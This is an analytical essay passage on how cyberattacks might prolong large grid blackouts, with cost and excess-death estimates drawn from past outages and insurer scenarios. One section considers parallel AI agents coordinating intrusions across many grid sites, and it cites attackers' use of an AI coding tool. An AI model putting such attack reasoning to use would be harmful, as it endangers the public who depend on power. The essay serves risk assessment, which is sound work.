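An ordinary cascade lasts about a day. Van der Merwe analyses two ways attackers could stretch it to a week. They could damage critical equipment, which someone would have to repair or replace before the power could return. Or they could trigger a cascade and then keep the grid from restarting.

To take the first route, attackers would have to get past the protections that defeated the attack in Kyiv in 2016. If they succeeded, replacing large transformers could take years. The second route doesn't require damaging equipment, but the attackers have to keep overcoming defenders who now know they are there.

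To illustrate how attackers could prolong a blackout by spoiling restarts, suppose each restart takes 16 hours, as in Spain, and the attackers have a fixed chance of ruining each attempt just before it succeeds. If that chance is 50%, the blackout lasts 32 hours on average. For an average of a week, the chance would have to be about 90%. This somewhat understates the attackers' prospects, because later attempts may take longer as backup batteries at substations run down and operators who have seen sabotage check everything before trying again.

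The number of targets also depends on whether the aim is to start a blackout or to sustain one. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations reports an older view that disabling a handful of targets could cause widespread outages, and a federal analysis leaked in 2014 put the number at nine substations. Van der Merwe's figure is dozens to hundreds. Both ranges could be right, because a grid under strain can collapse after a few failures, but to keep it down for a week, attackers would have to interfere at many places where operators could start restoring power.

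He finds no single technical step that blocks either route. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills in attacks on all those targets. A team would need people who can break into networks, others who understand relays and generators, and others who can predict how the whole grid will react.

### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

Parallel AI agents might remove this obstacle, since every copy of a capable model can work on both exploits and relay settings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI programs could "coordinate assaults across multiple targets simultaneously" and so let individuals cause disruption that once required a government. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 targeted dozens of organisations but got into only a few, and spying, unlike a blackout on this scale, does not require every intrusion to succeed on the same day.

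Even with unlimited labour, agents would still have to learn the details of each site, get past its independent protection, and predict how the grid will react, which is very hard. ENTSO-E's panel had 49 members and full access to the operators' data, and it still took ten months to explain the Iberian blackout. An attacker has to predict a cascade in advance, with worse data and no rehearsal. Attackers can partly compensate by hitting more sites than they think they need, which is where abundant labour helps them most.

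The difficulty of coordinating an attack seems to be one of the limits less likely to last. It comes mostly from a shortage of skilled people working together, which AI developers are trying to end in other industries. Physical protection and the operators' ability to restart the grid are better reasons to expect the worst case to remain difficult to cause.

Van der Merwe concludes instead that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it, because an AI system that let less skilled attackers do all this would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. That seems right, since a system that could run 200 intrusions at once could presumably also write a destructive worm, which needs less knowledge of any particular site. But this argument is about what should trigger developers' safeguards, and it would hold even if the blackout were quite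 likely.

### Attacks of $10 billion, and what states could do

Van der Merwe thinks that $10 billion attacks on the grid, which he considers easier, may make more useful thresholds. They seem easier because they require a tenth of the disruption. In his scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, or 700 million person-days, which implies a loss of about $143 per person per day, so $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days. Attackers could reach that by cutting off 10 million people for a week or 100 million people for 17 hours. In the second case they would only have to start a cascade, because an ordinary restart takes long enough to keep the power out for that time.

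Murray and colleagues include a grid attack by a leading cyber power among their nine risk models. The attacker cuts off about a million customers and aims to cause billions of dollars in direct losses, while staying below the level that would trigger "unequivocal retaliation". If each customer represents 2.5 people, the loss at van der Merwe's rate is about $360 million a day. Losses would pass $1 billion on the third day but would take four weeks to reach $10 billion. A government that wants to hurt a rival without starting a war would therefore probably stop well short of a major attack.

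Van der Merwe thinks the effect of giving the top states better AI is unclear, because outside active conflict, fear of retaliation restrains them more than lack of skill does.

The best recent example from an active conflict is the blackout in Caracas during the American raid of January 2026. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that power returned at several substations within two hours, which one former Air Force cyber officer took as a sign that they had not been bombed. But CyberScoop reports physical damage to at least three substations, which experts thought could explain the outages without any hacking. The attackers may have wanted only a brief, local power cut, so the case is weak evidence of how large a blackout they could have caused.

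### Lloyd's scenario, and why it costs more

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, describes the first of van der Merwe's routes. In its scenario, a group hires programmers to plant malware in the control rooms of American power stations. The malware reaches more than 100 sites, but protective relays prevent the attack at 57% of them. One day in July, the attackers damage 50 generators. Operators also shut down undamaged generators until they understand the cause, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power. Half of the supply is back within three days, and the remaining areas wait up to two weeks.

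The blackout would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario. Lloyd's presents the scenario as a stress test for insurers, not a forecast. It calls the scenario improbable but places it among the once-in-200-years risks that insurers must be able to survive.

Johansmeyer finds these figures hard to believe. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. Lloyd's scenario affects almost twice as many people but costs more than 24 times as much.

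Most of that gap comes from duration. If power returns at a steady pace in each of Lloyd's two phases, the average victim goes without it for five days, or about 465 million person-days in total. The 2003 blackout comes to about 60 million person-days if everyone lost power for the 29 hours that Johansmeyer gives. Scaling the 2003 blackout's $10 billion cost for the extra person-days and inflation gives roughly $100 billion in 2015 dollars, close to van der Merwe's figure. That leaves a factor of about 2.4 unexplained.

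| | Person-days | Cost | Cost per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | 60 million | Up to $10 billion | Up to $165 |
| Lloyd's main scenario | About 465 million | $243 billion | About $520 |
| Van der Merwe's scenario | 700 million | $100 billion | $143 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 25 million | Up to €4.5 billion | Up to €180 |

The average American produced about $155 a day in 2015. Lloyd's estimate of $520 per person-day is more than three times that, so most of the loss must fall outside the blacked-out area or after power returns. The Cambridge team counts such losses because it adds up the output that the whole economy loses over five years. Van der Merwe's estimate of $143 is just under 60% of what the average American now produces in a day. Lloyd's figure is possible if a long blackout bankrupts firms and scares off investment, but no past blackout of this kind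 is known to have caused losses on that scale.

The figures for 2003 and 2025 are also rough. In 2003, many people got their power back in less than 29 hours, which would make the true cost per day higher. Johansmeyer notes that early estimates for Spain and Portugal started as low as "tens of millions of euros".

Estimates based on hurricanes and winter storms are much higher, but they include damage other than the loss of power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases its estimate for a nationwide AI-caused disruption on what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if they had hit the entire country. That estimate includes flooded houses and torn-off roofs, which a cyberattack would not cause.

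### Deaths in real blackouts

Four blackouts with other causes give some idea of how many people the scenario might kill.

| Blackout | People without power, and for how long | Cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million, about 29 hours in New York | Under $10 billion | About 90 extra in New York City |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million, the last of them for 11 months | About $90 billion, including all storm damage | About 3,000 from all effects of the hurricane |
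| Texas, 2021 | About 18 million, 42 hours on average | $80–130 billion by early estimates, including frost damage | 246 by the official count |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million, up to 17 hours | Up to €4.5 billion | 8 reported, about 167 extra in Spain |

Most of the deaths in Spain, as in the ransomware studies, are visible only in statistics. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compared deaths that week with the number expected given the season, temperature and holidays. Few extra people died on the day of the blackout. Over the next two days, Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (interval 28 to 300), particularly among women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear excess. Another estimate for Spain, 147 excess deaths over three days, has an interval that includes zero.

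To illustrate the possible death toll of the week-long scenario, we can divide the deaths in each blackout by the person-days without power, then multiply that rate by 700 million person-days.

| Blackout | Person-days | Deaths per million person-days | Deaths at that rate in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 10 million | 9 | 6,500 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 310 million | 10 | 6,700 |
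| Texas, 2021 | 31 million | 8 | 5,500 |
| Spain, 2025 | 20 million | 8 | 5,700 |

The close agreement is partly luck. The interval for Spain alone runs from about 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, and BuzzFeed News estimated the Texas toll at around 700, nearly three times the official count. The Puerto Rican and Texan tolls also include people the storms would have killed even if the power had stayed on.

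The rates for New York and Spain come from blackouts of about a day. Over a week, the daily toll could rise as hospital generators run short of fuel and towns lose their water when the pumps stop. It could also fall, because some of the frail people who die on the first day might have died within weeks anyway. Weather matters a great deal. Many of the Texan victims died of cold, and frost burst pipes in unheated houses, so a January blackout could kill far more people and cost far more than one in May.

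Even so, a blackout of this size would very probably kill more than a thousand people. At eight deaths per million person-days, a thousand people would die if about 18 million lost power for a week. At van der Merwe's rate, that blackout would cost only about $18 billion. An attack on the grid could therefore be a catastrophe because of its death toll even if it cost far less than $100 billion, which makes the difficulty of a $100 billion attack less reassuring.

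### Hurricanes, unrest and an opponent who keeps attacking

Johansmeyer's 2025 study finds very little evidence in past disasters to support the common fear that a long blackout would lead to riots. There was no unrest after the 2003 blackout. There was also none during the long outage Hurricane Ida caused in Louisiana in 2021, despite extreme heat, the pandemic and another major hurricane the year before. An insurance database of American catastrophes going back to 1949 records no civil unrest linked to a natural disaster.

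The main exception is New York in 1977, when a 25-hour blackout led to looting and arson that may have caused 80% of the economic damage. A similar blackout in 1965 was peaceful. Johansmeyer argues that unrest depends more on existing grievances than on how long the power is out or how many people lose it. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after natural disasters worldwide since 1970, though earlier researchers counted 176 and 225.

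His evidence is good enough to reject the idea that blackouts usually cause riots. It is less informative about how 100 million people would behave after six days without power, because the 2003 blackout was short and Ida's was regional. Unrest is also a poor measure of severity, since Ida caused more than 80 deaths without a riot.

Johansmeyer also doubts that a cyberattack could keep the power off for a week, because its damage is more localised than a hurricane's and quicker to fix. But attackers could undo repairs, which doesn't happen once a hurricane has passed. In its failed attack on the Ukrainian grid in April 2022, Russia used malware designed to hinder restoration, and Johansmeyer acknowledges that nobody knows how much it would have prolonged the outage.

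Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine are a better guide than hurricanes to the effects of repeated attacks. In November 2022 they left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. Rolling blackouts became routine, and the grid came close to collapse. Hurricanes are clearly a poor guide to how long outages last under repeated attack. The strikes did not produce the unrest that people fear, but Ukrainians knew who was attacking them, and a country that did not know might react differently.

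A cyberattack is harder to repeat than a missile strike, because defenders can close the route the hackers used. To sustain a blackout, hackers would need many hidden ways in, or the ability to find new ones within hours, and fast AI agents could help with this. The operators' best response is to disconnect the computers and run equipment by hand. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and the effects of their attacks, and warns that putting more AI into critical systems may weaken that barrier. Changes in grid equipment may also help defenders. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that spreading generation and batteries over many sites would force attackers to disrupt far more targets, and that advanced batteries may eventually help restart the grid.

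Outside help would also be much scarcer than after a hurricane. If all 4.7 million people in Louisiana had lost power in 2021, there would have been about 70 Americans elsewhere for each person without power, and their utilities could have sent crews and spare parts. If 100 million people lost power, there would be fewer than three Americans elsewhere for each of them, and the utilities serving those areas might keep their crews at home in case they were attacked next.
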